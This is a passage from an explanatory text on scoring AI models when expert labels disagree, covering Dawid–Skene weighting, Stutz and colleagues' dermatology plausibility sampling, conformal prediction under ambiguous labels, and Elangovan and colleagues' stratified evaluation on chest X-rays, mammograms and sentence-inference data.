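When the method next updates the error tables, this X-ray counts as 0.85 of a diseased case and 0.15 of a healthy one. Reader B answered "absent", which counts as 0.85 of a missed case. If the probabilities of disease on all of B's X-rays add up to 40, and the X-rays B marked "present" contribute 27 of that, B's new sensitivity is 27/40, or about 0.68.

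A single reader outweighs two others when the odds of that reader being right exceed the product of theirs. A's odds are 0.95/0.05, or 19. The odds for B and C are about 1.9 each, and their product is about 3.4. B and C would each have to be right more than about 81% of the time to outweigh A. The result also depends on prevalence. If only 10% of the X-rays showed the disease, the same three labels would give a probability of 0.38, and the weighted answer would return to "absent".

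Under the second view, answers earn partial credit, because making the most probable answer the new key would discard the uncertainty again. An AI model that outputs "present" earns 0.85 of a point on this X-ray, and one that outputs "absent" earns 0.15. Under a majority vote, the first would earn 0 and the second would earn 1.

The same idea works when experts draw outlines instead of choosing labels. The STAPLE method estimates the probable true outline of a skin lesion, weighting each annotator by their estimated sensitivity and specificity, according to *A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2022).

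### From ranked diagnoses to a range of scores

Dermatologists looking at a photograph often cannot settle on one diagnosis, so they write a *differential diagnosis*, a list of possible conditions with the most likely first. Error tables suit such lists poorly, and with 419 possible conditions, each rater's table would need more than 175,000 entries. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google developed a different approach in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (2023).

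Their dataset came from an earlier Google project, described in *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2019). It contains 16,225 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii, each with up to three photographs from ordinary digital cameras. Stutz and colleagues held back 1,939 cases for testing. At least three dermatologists, with 5 to 30 years of experience, had labelled each case.

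The usual measure for such a task is *top-k accuracy*, the share of cases in which the reference diagnosis is among the k conditions the model rates most probable. Google Research's *Using Deep Learning to Inform Differential Diagnoses of Skin Diseases* reports that the earlier Google system scored 71% for top-1 and 93% for top-3 against the vote of three dermatologists. Stutz and colleagues replace that fixed reference diagnosis with many possible ones, in three stages.

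**Turning the lists into shares**

Six dermatologists gave these diagnoses for one skin growth. A hemangioma is a harmless growth of blood vessels, melanoma is a dangerous cancer, and a nevus is a mole.

| Dermatologist | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pyogenic granuloma | Hemangioma | Melanoma |
| 2 | Angiokeratoma | Atypical nevus | – |
| 3 | Hemangioma | Melanocytic nevus, melanoma or bruising (tied) | – |
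| 4 | Hemangioma, melanoma or skin tag (tied) | – | – |
| 5 | Melanoma | – | – |
| 6 | Hemangioma | Melanoma | Melanocytic nevus |

*Inverse rank normalization* gives one point to a first choice, half a point to a second and a third of a point to a third. Tied conditions split the points equally. Hemangioma gets 1/2 + 1 + 1/3 + 1, or 2.83 points, and melanoma gets 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/3 + 1 + 1/2, or 2.33. Dividing by the total of 8.67 points gives hemangioma a share of 0.33 and melanoma 0.27. Stutz and colleagues call these shares *plausibilities* and write them as λ. The standard evaluation keeps only hemangioma, as the correct answer.

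Another six dermatologists would have written different lists, so the shares of 0.33 and 0.27 are uncertain. The researchers therefore draw 1,000 random sets of plausibilities from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates shares that add up to 1. The draws centre on the calculated shares, and a *reliability* parameter, γ, sets how tightly they cluster. γ works roughly like the number of experts, so a higher value means more trust in the panel. Melanoma overtakes hemangioma in about 40% of draws when γ is 10 and in about 22% when γ is 100.

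**Score the AI model on every draw and average.** In symbols,

adjusted top-k accuracy = average over cases and draws of 1[top condition in the draw is among the model's k answers]

where the bracket counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not. The *annotation certainty* of a case is the share of draws in which its most frequent winner comes first. If the same condition wins every time, the certainty is 1 and the case counts just as it would in an ordinary evaluation.

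Two classifiers in the study each gave three answers for the growth above. Classifier A listed atypical nevus, hemangioma and melanocytic nevus, and classifier B listed hemangioma, melanocytic nevus and melanoma. Both lists contain hemangioma, so the standard evaluation gives both full marks, although A left out the cancer that five of the six dermatologists had listed. On the adjusted measure, A scored 0.52 and B scored 0.99.

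Inverse ranks are a rule of thumb, and nothing in the theory says that a second choice deserves exactly half a point. Stutz and colleagues therefore also tried the *Plackett–Luce* model, which describes how an expert might produce a list. The expert picks the first condition with a probability equal to its plausibility, removes it, and picks the next from what remains. The chance of the list "hemangioma, then melanoma" is

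λ_hemangioma × λ_melanoma / (1 − λ_hemangioma)

With plausibilities of 0.5 and 0.3, that is 0.5 × 0.3/0.5, or 0.3. For tied conditions, the calculation adds up the chances of every order that fits. The researchers then worked backwards from the actual lists to the plausibilities that could have produced them, again drawing samples rather than using a single estimate. To represent greater trust, they counted each dermatologist's list up to ten times.

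### Why the standard score was too high

Annotation certainty was well below 1 in at least a quarter of the test cases. By contrast, CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs of animals and vehicles, each labeled by about 50 raters, had only 178 test images out of 10,000 with a certainty below 0.99.

Stutz and colleagues tested four classifiers, picked at random from 30 that they had trained. Adjusted top-3 accuracy fell as they lowered their trust in the dermatologists, and the standard evaluation typically gave a higher score. Changing the level of trust alone could move the results by several percentage points. They graph these changes with bands of one standard deviation and give no 95% intervals. At a medium level of trust, one classifier's accuracy differed by up to 4 points between the best and worst of the 1,000 draws. If the draws follow a bell curve, a range of 4 points implies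 a standard deviation of about 0.6 and a 95% interval about 2.4 points wide. This interval covers only the uncertainty about the labels, not the uncertainty from testing on a limited number of patients.

A little arithmetic shows why the standard score was higher. Let c be the share of draws in which the standard answer stays on top, s the chance that the classifier's list includes that answer, and t the chance that the list includes the condition that replaces it. The adjusted accuracy is

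c × s + (1 − c) × t

which is lower than s whenever t is lower than s. With c at 0.7, s at 0.9 and t at 0.6, accuracy on the uncertain cases falls from 90% to 81%. If these make up a quarter of the test set, the overall score drops by a little over 2 points. The classifiers had good reason to do better on the standard answer, since the researchers had chosen the final version of each by its top-3 accuracy against exactly that kind of answer.

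Nobody checked the adjusted scores against biopsies, so "too high" here means only that the standard score was higher than the classifiers' average score over all the answers that the statistical model treated as possible. Whether the lower figure is closer to the classifiers' accuracy on the patients' real conditions depends on how good that model is.

Stutz and colleagues also examined why the dermatologists disagreed. They distinguish *annotation uncertainty*, which comes from an imperfect labelling process, from *inherent uncertainty*, which comes from missing information and which more or better raters don't reduce. Two US dermatologists reviewed cases with especially low certainty. They attributed most of the disagreement to inconclusive photographs or missing information, and blamed mistakes or inexperience in only a few cases. The review was informal, but the certainty estimates are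 consistent with its findings. For at least 250 cases, placing more trust in the raters did not seem to increase certainty.

The adjusted score treats these two kinds of uncertainty differently. Suppose 1,000 dermatologists look at a photograph, and 600 diagnose eczema and 400 psoriasis. Eczema will come first in almost every draw, so the annotation certainty is close to 1 and a model that answers "psoriasis" gets no credit. Yet no one can tell from the photograph which disease the patient has. People who hold the fourth view would instead score the model against the whole 60–40 label distribution.

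Stutz and colleagues partly addressed this with *set accuracy*, which requires a model's top two or three conditions to match the top two or three in the draw. All four classifiers scored far lower on it, and their ranking changed. They were evidently much better at identifying the experts' first choice than their second and third. In practice, a poor second or third suggestion could needlessly frighten a patient.

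Uncertain labels also make it harder to separate dangerous cases from harmless ones. Every condition in the dataset has a fixed risk level of low, medium or high, and developers often report accuracy on high-risk cases alone. Sorting 419 conditions into three levels raised the average certainty, but many cases still had evidence for more than one level. An evaluator cannot be sure whether the growth that might be a hemangioma or a melanoma belongs in the high-risk group. The high-risk cases also had fewer raters on average, though those raters named a larger number of different conditions.

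### Sets of answers with a promised hit rate

An AI system can also report its uncertainty by returning a set of possible answers. *Conformal prediction* chooses this set so that it contains the true answer with a specified probability, written 1 − α. For a probability of 90%, α is 0.1.

The method needs a classifier that gives each condition a probability, and a *calibration set* of cases with known answers. Suppose there are 99 calibration cases. The threshold τ is the tenth smallest of the 99 probabilities that the classifier gave to the correct answers, say 0.08. For a new patient, the method returns every condition with a probability of at least 0.08. This set has a 90% chance of containing the correct answer, because the probability given to the new patient's correct answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and so has a 10% chance of being among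 the lowest ten. In general, for an allowed error rate α, τ is the ⌊α(n + 1)⌋-th smallest of n probabilities, where the brackets mean rounding down. The method works even with a poor classifier, although the sets will be large. The cases do have to be *exchangeable*, meaning that the new patient could just as well have been one of the calibration cases.

The promise fails if the "known answers" are majority labels on ambiguous cases. Suppose a rash is eczema in 60% of patients and psoriasis in 40%, with no visible difference. A perfect classifier gives eczema 0.6 and psoriasis 0.4 every time, and the experts' majority label is always eczema. Every calibration number is therefore 0.6, so the threshold is 0.6 and every set contains only eczema. These sets include the majority label 100% of the time but the patient's actual disease only 60% of the time, and a benchmark that uses the same majority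 labels would not reveal the shortfall.

Stutz, Roy and colleagues found the same problem in the dermatology data (*Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, 2023). They calibrated prediction sets on voted labels to reach 72% coverage, but coverage measured against the experts' annotations fell short by 10% on average.

Their remedy, *Monte Carlo conformal prediction*, draws m labels at random for each calibration case according to the plausibilities, then calibrates on all the draws together. In the rash example, about 40% of the calibration numbers are now 0.4, so the threshold drops to 0.4 and every set contains both diseases. The method closed the gap on the dermatology data. On an artificial dataset with three overlapping classes and known true labels, ten draws per case restored coverage to the 95% target.

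Drawing several labels has a cost in what mathematicians can prove. The m copies of a calibration case share the same photograph, so they are no longer exchangeable with a new patient. Stutz and colleagues get around this with *p-values*. For a candidate answer y,

ρ(y) = (number of calibration cases whose probability is no higher than y's, plus 1) / (n + 1)

and the set contains every answer with ρ(y) above α. One round of draws, with a single label per case, gives a valid p-value, which means that the true answer's ρ is at or below α with a probability of at most α. Averaging over m rounds makes the result steadier, but the average of several related p-values need not be a valid p-value. Twice the average always is. The chance of leaving out the true answer is therefore at most 2α, and the guaranteed coverage is 1 − 2α, or 80% when the target is 90%. In the experiments, coverage stayed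 close to the full 1 − α.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction*, restore the stronger guarantee by other means. An *e-value* is a quantity that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1. By Markov's inequality, it reaches 1/α with a probability of at most α. Their basic version is

E = S_new / average of all n + 1 scores

where S is a score that is higher when an answer fits worse, such as the negative logarithm of its probability. The set contains every answer for which E is below 1/α. Expected values can be averaged however closely the quantities depend on each other, so an average of e-values is still an e-value and nothing has to be doubled.

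| Method | Proven coverage | If α = 0.1 | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, one draw per case | 1 − α | 90% | Results vary with the labels drawn |
| Monte Carlo, several draws | 1 − 2α | 80% | Weaker guarantee than the coverage seen in practice |
| Monte Carlo with a second calibration group | (1 − α)(1 − δ) | 89.1% if δ = 0.01 | Needs more calibration cases |
| E-values | 1 − α | 90% | Sets can be much larger |

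The last drawback can be serious, because Markov's inequality is cautious. With 99 calibration scores that average 0.5 and α at 0.1, the e-value set includes every condition with a probability above about 0.4%. If those scores follow an exponential distribution, the ordinary ranking method would use a threshold of around 30%. A doctor may learn more from the shorter list, even though the proof behind it is weaker.

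None of these guarantees applies to the patient's actual condition. Stutz and colleagues point out that nobody has labels drawn from the true distribution, so they can guarantee coverage only of the labels that experts would give, combined in the chosen way. The guarantee also holds only on average over all cases, so the set for one ambiguous photograph may leave out a condition that several experts would have named.

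### Shared errors and the choice of trust

Both Dawid–Skene and the Plackett–Luce version assume that, once the truth about a case is fixed, experts make mistakes independently of one another. If three readers who are each right 80% of the time all answer "absent", and both answers were equally likely beforehand, this assumption gives odds of 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, in favour of "absent", which is a probability of 98%. If the three readers always make the same mistakes, their answers provide only as much evidence as one reader's, and the correct probability is 80%.

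Experts do make the same mistakes, as when two of the three breast-biopsy panel members missed the same tiny cancer. Chew and colleagues split labelling errors into parts that come from the item, from the rater's lasting habits and from passing circumstances such as tiredness. They found evidence of all three in a dataset of judgments about sentences. A blurred image or an ambiguous sentence can mislead every rater at once, which violates the independence assumption. A later model, GLAD, adds a difficulty for each item, so everyone's labels count for less on hard items, but it still cannot detect when everyone is wrong in the same direction.

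The original error tables ignore differences between cases with the same diagnosis. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) used such a table to simulate nine dermatologists for each of about 25,000 skin images, and described the result as a deliberate simplification. The chance of confusing one disease with another depends on the diagnosis, not the photograph, so the simulated dermatologists are as likely to miss a textbook melanoma as a pale one.

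No amount of voting data can reveal a bias that all the raters share. If a set of yes-or-no labels fits raters who are right 90% of the time, it fits equally well if every true answer is reversed and the raters are wrong 90% of the time. Dawid–Skene normally arrives at the first explanation because it starts from the vote shares. In effect, it measures reliability by agreement with other raters, so it can rate a specialist as unreliable for being the only one to recognise a rare disease. To detect a shared bias, researchers need outside evidence, such as biopsies for a random sample of cases, which lets them estimate the raters' real error rates.

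The trust level, γ, is also a choice. Stutz and colleagues do not claim to know the right value and recommend reporting scores over a range. The standard evaluation in effect sets γ to infinity without stating it. Scores also depend on how the lists are combined. For a scalp condition on which three dermatologists named no diagnosis in common, classifier A scored 0.27 under Plackett–Luce and 0.40 under inverse ranks, and classifier B scored 0.42 and 0.62. A developer who chose the method and trust level after seeing the results could pick a flattering score. Publishing the individual labels gives some protection, because others can then recalculate the scores with different settings. Google DeepMind has released the dermatologists' annotations along with its code in *Evaluation and calibration with uncertain ground truth*.

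Elangovan and colleagues accept that studies like the dermatology one demonstrate a problem, but argue that these studies do not explain why it occurs or show whether it is universal or specific to one dataset or model. Their own explanation starts from the agreement rate and does not require error tables or a trust parameter.

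## The third view: keep the majority label but report scores by certainty

People who hold the third view keep the majority label as the correct answer but record how many experts chose it. They then report a model's scores separately for items on which the experts agreed and items on which they disagreed, which is called *stratified evaluation*.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for this view in *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*. They posted the paper in January 2026 as *The Evaluation Gap in Medicine, AI and LLMs* and have since changed its title but not its central argument. They dispute the claim that an AI model is as good as a doctor because the two get similar scores. One such claim rested on a model's F1 of 0.60 on chest X-rays, against 0.62 for radiologists. If a competent radiologist could not have scored much more than 0.62 on those X-rays,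 a weak model could get a similar score without having the same skill.

### What a further expert would score

Suppose that a further expert from the same group picks the majority label with probability p. The agreement rate gives an estimate of p, so if three of five radiologists chose the majority label, p is 0.6. Suppose also that experts answer independently of each other. Each item then works like the toss of a biased coin, and over N items

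expected accuracy = p

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/N)

The standard error measures how far a score typically strays from p through luck.

An expert can be equally skilled on two sets of items and still score very differently if p differs. On 100 items with p = 0.6, the expected accuracy is 60% and the standard error is √(0.24/100), or 4.9 percentage points. About 95% of experts would score between 50% and 70%, and fewer than 1 in 50,000 would reach 80%. With p = 0.9, the expected accuracy is 90%, the standard error is 3 points, and 99% of experts would score at least 80%.

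Someone who answers yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin has an expected score of 50%. When p is 0.9, the expert's expected score is 40 points higher. When p is 0.6, it is only 10 points higher, and the coin-flipper would tie with her or beat her by luck about 9% of the time on 100 items and about a quarter of the time on 30 items. If the experts are evenly divided, p is 0.5, and the two have the same expected score no matter how many items there are.

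In a real benchmark p varies from item to item, and the expected accuracy is the average. For enlarged hearts in the CheXpert collection, five radiologists split three to two on 142 X-rays, split four to one on 196 and agreed fully on 162. The expected accuracy is

(142 × 0.6 + 196 × 0.8 + 162 × 1.0) / 500 = 0.81

Three other radiologists read the same X-rays, and their average accuracy was also 0.81. Based on the votes, 81% is the expected score for a typical radiologist, even though it looks mediocre. Expected accuracy predicts how experts will score, and researchers dispute whether p also limits a machine's score.

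### Why rare findings lower F1

F1 depends on p and on how common the finding is. Let m be the share of items that the key lists as "present". If the expert matches the key on a share p of both kinds of item, her correct findings make up mp of all items, her misses m(1 − p) and her false alarms (1 − m)(1 − p). F1 equals twice the correct findings, divided by twice the correct findings plus all the errors. The misses and false alarms add up to 1 − p, so

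expected F1 = 2mp / (2mp + 1 − p)

In 100 X-rays with m at 0.1 and p at 0.9, the expert finds 9 of the 10 "present" cases but also raises 9 false alarms among the 90 "absent" ones. Her accuracy is 90%, but her precision is only 9/18, and her F1 is 0.18/0.28, or 0.64.

| Share of "present" items (m) | Expected F1 if p = 0.6 | Expected F1 if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.64 |
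| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

An expert who agrees with her colleagues nine times out of ten can therefore have an F1 of 0.64. For the same reason, nobody should compare F1 scores between two groups of items without checking m in each.

### Radiologists and AI models on the same 500 X-rays

CheXpert is suitable for testing these ideas because eight radiologists read each of its 500 test X-rays. Irvin and colleagues used five radiologists' readings for the answer key and kept the other three for comparison. None of the radiologists saw the patient's history or earlier scans.

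Elangovan and colleagues tested three Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.0 Preview and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. These were general-purpose models from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones have since replaced them. The researchers asked whether the patient had each condition, without tuning the question to the model. The results are therefore a poor guide to current models or specialised X-ray software, but they can still show how agreement among experts affects a comparison.

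The three comparison radiologists scored much as the formula predicts. Their average accuracy was 95% where the other five all agreed and 63% where the five split three to two. This is good evidence for the theory because these three did not help write the answer key.

The table compares them with Gemini 3.0 Preview on two findings. *Support devices* are objects such as tubes and pacemakers.

| Finding and agreement rate | X-rays | F1, radiologists | F1, Gemini | Accuracy, radiologists | Accuracy, Gemini |
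|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support devices, 1.0 | 345 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Support devices, 0.8 | 105 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Support devices, 0.6 | 50 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Enlarged heart, 1.0 | 162 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Enlarged heart, 0.8 | 196 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Enlarged heart, 0.6 | 142 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

Across all 500 X-rays, the radiologists and Gemini had nearly the same F1 scores for enlarged hearts, at 0.68 and 0.66. On the X-rays where all five radiologists agreed, Gemini was 0.35 behind. For support devices, it was 0.22 behind at full agreement and slightly ahead at 0.6 agreement. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that the disputed X-rays had hidden the model's weakness.

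The enlarged-heart result is much weaker evidence than it looks, because only six of those 162 X-rays (3.7%) showed an enlarged heart according to the key. Gemini found four of the six and wrongly flagged 13 other X-rays. Finding one more enlarged heart would have raised its F1 from 0.35 to 0.42, and finding one fewer would have lowered it to 0.27. The accuracy gap was only 0.07, with Gemini making about 15 errors and a typical radiologist three or four.

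Gemini 3.1 Pro found none of the six enlarged hearts. Its F1 was therefore zero, compared with 0.70 for the radiologists, but its accuracy was 96%, two points below theirs. Anyone who answered "absent" every time would have scored the same 96%. With so few enlarged hearts, neither measure is much evidence of how well a model recognises one.

The support-devices gap is much more reliable. It is based on 345 X-rays, about 158 of which showed a device, and it appears in accuracy as well as F1. Gemini's accuracy was 26 points lower than the radiologists', with a standard error of about 2.4 points. Gemini reported a device on roughly half of the X-rays that had none. GPT-5.1 made the same kind of error and also had 72% accuracy.

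Gemini's F1 score was higher than the radiologists' at low agreement, but that doesn't make it the better reader. There were only 50 X-rays in that group, and Gemini's precision and recall imply that it answered "present" on 48 of them. Someone who answered "present" on all 50 without looking would have scored an F1 of 0.73, which also beats the radiologists' 0.72. The radiologists were still more accurate on these disputed X-rays, although their lead shrank from 26 points to 5.

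A similar quirk causes an apparent reversal between two Gemini versions. Averaged over the nine findings in the paper's full results, Gemini 3.0 Preview's F1 beats Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 0.48 to 0.39 at full agreement but loses by 0.53 to 0.59 at 0.6 agreement. Almost all of the reversal comes from one finding, a widened shadow of the heart and central chest. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.62 on it and Gemini 3.0 Preview scored 0.05, because the newer model hardly ever reported it. Answering "present" every time would have scored 0.59. Without that finding, the two models tie at 0.59. There is no reversal in accuracy, where the newer model leads by 61% to 48% at low agreement and by 85% to 63% at full agreement.

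### Mammograms, sentences and summaries

The paper's largest dataset is also the hardest to interpret. It comes from *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), a study of breast screening in Germany. Two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms. If either finds something suspicious, they meet with a head radiologist and decide together whether to call her back.

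Elangovan and colleagues compared the radiologists' label with the AI system's prediction for the 201,079 women whose radiologists worked without AI help. When the two human readers agreed, the AI system's F1 was 0.11, compared with 1.00 for a human reader. When they disagreed, it was 0.39 compared with 0.48, so the gap shrank from 0.89 to 0.09.

The human scores here are not independent evidence, because they come from the same labels used to make the answer key. No further radiologist had read the mammograms, so Elangovan and colleagues simulated one by picking at random from those labels. When the labels all match, this simulated reader always scores 1.00. The first two readers also take part in the head radiologist's meeting, which breaks the assumption that experts answer independently.

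The AI system's low scores are more simply explained by how they appear to have been calculated. The system tags mammograms as "normal" when they look clearly harmless, so that radiologists can read them faster. It left 93,915 of the women (46.7%) without that tag, and the published scores fit a calculation that counts all of them as AI findings of disease. But the radiologists' labels were "suspicious" for only about 4.5% of all the women. Under that calculation, at least nine in ten of the AI system's "findings" would be false alarms, and its overall F1, which was 0.15, could not have exceeded 0.18 even if it had caught every suspicious case.

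Eisemann and colleagues report that radiologists found 1,202 cancers in this group, and that the system had tagged only 25 of those women's mammograms as normal. These results are more relevant to the system's purpose, and the large gap at full agreement is therefore weak evidence about whether the system can recognise cancer.

The language results are easier to trust. In *natural language inference*, a rater reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. Elangovan and colleagues reused the answers of four models from around 2024 on two large collections of sentence pairs, MNLI and SNLI, with five human labels for nearly every pair. These are the accuracies on one part of MNLI:

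| Model | Agreement 0.6 (1,599 pairs) | Agreement 0.8 (2,457 pairs) | Agreement 1.0 (5,759 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3 | 61% | 78% | 89% |
| Mistral Large | 59% | 75% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 | 55% | 68% | 75% |
| Mistral | 50% | 63% | 69% |

The gap between the best and worst models fell from 20 points at full agreement to 11 at low agreement, which supports the claim that disputed items separate strong and weak systems less well. But disputed items did still separate them. The models rank in the same order in every column, and with 1,599 pairs the standard error is only about 1.2 points. All four models also scored well above the 33% that guessing would earn on a question with three answers. Low agreement makes a comparison less efficient, but a large enough sample can make up for that unless the experts are split so evenly that no answer stands out.

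The last dataset concerns G-Eval, a method that uses a language model to grade summaries from 1 to 5. Three experts graded 1,600 summaries. On coherence, G-Eval's most frequent grade matched the experts' label on 19% of the summaries where all three experts differed, 29% where two agreed and 17% where all three agreed. The expected accuracies are 33%, 67% and 100%, so the shortfall grew from about 15 points to 84 as the experts agreed more.

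Nearly all of that growth comes from the rise in expected accuracy, since G-Eval's own accuracy hardly changed. Exact matching is also a strict test. If G-Eval graded every summary one point lower than the experts did, it would score zero despite putting the summaries in the right order. An earlier paper, *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024), compared the same grades by rank. G-Eval's correlation with the experts' median grade was 0.61 where all three experts agreed and 0.56 where they were most divided. So G-Eval ordered the clear cases fairly well and probably used the scale differently from the experts.

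### Agreement coefficients and AI judges

*Beyond correlation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, is mainly about AI judges. Developers often use one language model to grade another's output because people are slow and expensive. To justify this, they show that the judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. A common measure of agreement is *Krippendorff's alpha*, which uses the same scale as kappa and works with any number of raters.

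Elangovan and colleagues calculated alpha for Claude Sonnet 3 on the same part of MNLI, using the model's most frequent answer out of 20 for each pair.

| Sentence pairs | Share of pairs | Alpha among the people | Alpha between the people's majority and the model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
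| Fewer than four agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

On the pairs that everyone found clear, the model agrees with people less than they agree with each other. It seems to agree slightly better than they do when all pairs are counted, but that advantage comes entirely from the disputed pairs, where alpha among people is low because the researchers selected those pairs for disagreement.

This takes little skill. If two people disagree on a yes-or-no item, a third answer chosen at random must match one of them, so on such items a random labeller agrees with the people more than they agree with each other. In simulations, the random labeller's weakness became obvious only as people agreed on a larger share of the items.

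The table compares single human labels with a pooled model answer, which is a little unfair to the human raters because pooling removes noise. *Beyond correlation* therefore also compares the model with one human rater at a time. This can change which judge looks best. On the relevance of disputed summaries, Mistral Large's grades correlated best with the experts' median grade, and Claude Sonnet 3's correlated worst. Claude's grades correlated best with a single expert's, but all the correlations with the single expert were 0.22 or lower, so none of the three judges did well.

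Some coefficients can mislead even after items are split by rater agreement. MT-Bench, a collection of human preferences between chatbot replies, had 26 comparisons of the models Alpaca and GPT-3.5 on which all the human raters agreed. GPT-4, acting as judge, matched them on 85% of these, yet alpha was −0.05, which suggests no agreement. People had preferred GPT-3.5 in 92% of the comparisons, and lopsided answers lower alpha just as they lower kappa, so raw agreement is the better guide here.

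A single coefficient can also hide a simple flaw in a judge. When grading coherence, Mistral Large had an alpha of 0.49 with the experts' median grades. The experts' median was 5 for more than 24% of the summaries, but the model hardly ever gave a 5. The researchers found this by plotting the two sets of grades side by side. They also propose a measure, close to the fourth view, of how well the spread of a judge's grades matches that of people's grades.

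### What five raters can reveal

Everything so far depends on knowing p, and a small panel gives a poor estimate of it. According to *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026), most language benchmarks collect only three to five labels per item. Elangovan and colleagues recognise that more opinions would improve the estimate, but assume the observed agreement rate is close enough.

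That assumption fails badly on the most disputed items. If experts as a whole are evenly split on a yes-or-no item and five of them label it, one answer will always get more votes, but chance determines which one.

| Split among five raters | Chance | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Five to none | 1/16 | 1.0 |
| Four to one | 5/16 | 0.8 |
| Three to two | 10/16 | 0.6 |

The average agreement rate is 1/16 × 1.0 + 5/16 × 0.8 + 10/16 × 0.6 = 0.6875, but another expert would match the majority label only half the time. On a benchmark made entirely of such items, the method would predict an expert score of 69%, when the real score would be 50%. One item in 16 would even fall in the full-agreement group. With three raters, the average is further off, at 0.75.

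The bias is smaller when experts lean one way. If 80% of all experts favour one answer, five raters will show an average agreement rate of 81%, and a further expert will match their majority about 77% of the time. The gap is partly because most of the five raters choose the less popular answer in about 6% of cases.

In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels for each of 3,113 sentence pairs from SNLI and MNLI on which only three of the five original raters had agreed. The new majority label differed from the old one on 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs.

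Two examples show how different such pairs can be. In both, the original raters voted three to two that the statement follows from the description. In the first, a person glides with a huge parachute at sunrise, and the question is whether they are "falling to safety". The new raters split 50 to 50. In the second, a woman on a bench is wearing headphones, and the question is whether she is listening to music. Here, 93 of the 100 new raters said that the statement neither follows from the description nor contradicts it. A model that agreed with them would score zero on that item under the original label. A group of items with an agreement rate of 0.6 therefore mixes real disputes with clear questions on which a small panel happened to vote oddly.

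These raters were online workers who had passed a screening test, so the rates could differ for doctors. In CheXpert, the three comparison radiologists matched the key on 63% of the three-to-two splits, close to the 60% that such a split implies, so five readers seem to have been enough to predict the average agreement there. They matched it on 95% of the unanimous X-rays, since another reader can still disagree when the first five agree.

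Elangovan and colleagues allow for this by using a p of 0.97 instead of 1.0 for unanimous X-rays. The choice of p strongly affects the expected F1 for rare findings. For the 162 unanimous enlarged-heart X-rays, the expected F1 is 0.71 with p at 0.97, 0.83 at 0.985 and 1.00 at 1.0. Five raters' labels on a single X-ray are too few to distinguish between these values of p, so an expected F1 for a rare finding is only a rough guide.

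The main pattern still holds when researchers measure agreement more precisely. Nie and colleagues used the 100 labels to sort pairs by how much people disagreed. Model accuracy fell from about 90% on the clearest pairs to about 50% on the most disputed ones. They concluded that the models of 2020 had nearly solved the clear pairs, and questioned whether trying to raise scores on the rest was useful.

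### When to split the scores, and what to keep

Elangovan and colleagues advise evaluators to split results by agreement rate whenever the overall score is below 80%. For each group, evaluators should also report the number of items, the number of raters per item and the share of "present" cases. The researchers consider the evidence for a model's ability stronger if the model scores well on high-agreement items, if there are many such items, and if more experts labelled each one.

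The additional figures are useful because a reader who sees "162 X-rays, 3.7% present" can work out that an F1 score depends on six patients.

The 80% threshold is only a rule of thumb, and the paper miscalculates the probability used to justify it. The paper gives a 2% chance that a random labeller reaches 80% on 30 yes-or-no items, but its own formula gives about 0.07%; the 2% figure is right for 15 items. The threshold is therefore safer against pure guessing than the paper suggests, but a model can get a high score without skill in other ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 96% on the unanimous enlarged-heart X-rays would have passed easily. Evaluators would do better to split the results by certainty whenever they have the labellers' votes.

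Dropping the disputed items and reporting only the score at full agreement would remove many of the positive cases in Elangovan and colleagues' own data, and they do not recommend it. The CheXpert key lists 151 enlarged hearts, and 145 of them are on X-rays where at least one of the five radiologists disagreed. In the German screening data, the two readers disagreed about only 8% of the women, but those women account for about 40% of the "suspicious" labels. Experts agree more easily on obvious cases, which for many diseases are mostly healthy people. A benchmark with only those cases would leave out most of the patients for whom a doctor might want a second opinion.

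## The fourth view: several expert answers can be right, so score against all of them

People who hold the fourth view would score the model against every expert's answer, because they think the majority's and the minority's answers are both defensible on many disputed items. When scores are reported by certainty, a model that gives the minority's answer still loses the point, and the agreement rate only affects which group of items that loss is counted in.

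Basile and colleagues argue against comparing a model with a single answer. Many items have more than one correct answer, and even where only one is correct, raters disagree so often that it is hard to identify. They call the plan to minimise disagreement and repair datasets "a gross oversimplification". They attribute disagreement to the rater, the item and the context, and say it affects even tasks that look objective.

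### Variation instead of disagreement

Aroyo and Welty made an early case for this view in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), which treats differing labels as a range of reasonable interpretations. The view is now usually called "human label variation", a name Plank gave it in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022). Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the different answers cannot all be right. For example, if someone asks a friend whether everything is OK and the friend replies, "I'm just mad at my agent," one rater may take that as a no because the friend is angry, and another as a yes because nothing else is wrong.

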